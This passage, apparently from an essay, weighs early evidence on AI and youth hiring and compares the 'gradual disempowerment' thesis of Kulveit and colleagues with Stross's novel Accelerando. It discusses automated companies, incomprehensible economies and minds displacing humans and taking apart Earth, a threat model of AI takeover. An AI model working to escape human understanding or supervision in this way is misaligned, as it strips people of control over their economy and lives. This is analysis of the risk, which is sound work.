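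Other studies have also found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. That timing slightly weakens the case that AI is the cause, since ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year. Brookings, an American think tank, describes research on AI and jobs as still at a very early stage. AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody can yet say how much.

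None of these figures measures a loss of control over the economy. Young people have often struggled to find work in recessions, when humans ran the economy entirely, and people could lose control of it while almost everyone still had a job. Better evidence would include the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision.

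### The same decline in Stross's novel

*Accelerando* contains almost all of the economic part of this argument. Its automated companies deal mainly with one another, as in Critch's production web, and people can't follow the economy that results. Economics 2.0 would be a good example of "human-incomprehensible calculations".

The novel also illustrates both relative and absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative at Saturn, because people live well until the Vile Offspring want the planet, and it becomes absolute on Earth when the crops run out of light.

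Stross says much less about how states and culture give way. The uncollectable taxes and overloaded courts of the early chapters are believable first steps. But a few chapters later the old political systems are obsolete, and Stross never shows a parliament handing over its powers or voters agreeing to it. Religious leaders preach against uploading in the 2050s, but Stross doesn't explain why this resistance fails to change anything. Jedlička's complaint about missing conflict applies at least as well to Stross, though the omission is more excusable in a family story.

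The novel better depicts how individuals come to depend on machines. In chapter 3, a thief steals the glasses through which Manfred runs his software agents, and without them he can barely remember who he is. He had been handing over parts of his thinking to the agents for years, and each time it had made him more successful. By the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, this didn't disempower him as long as the agents did what he wanted, and it left him helpless only once somebody else had the glasses.

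Another difference is that the minds that take over in *Accelerando* partly descend from people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with AIs that people have built. In the 2050s these minds still remember being human, so they might keep some human values even without depending on human labour, and for a while they probably do. Thirty years later their descendants are taking Earth apart, so the human ancestry of these minds seems to have given people an extra generation or so.
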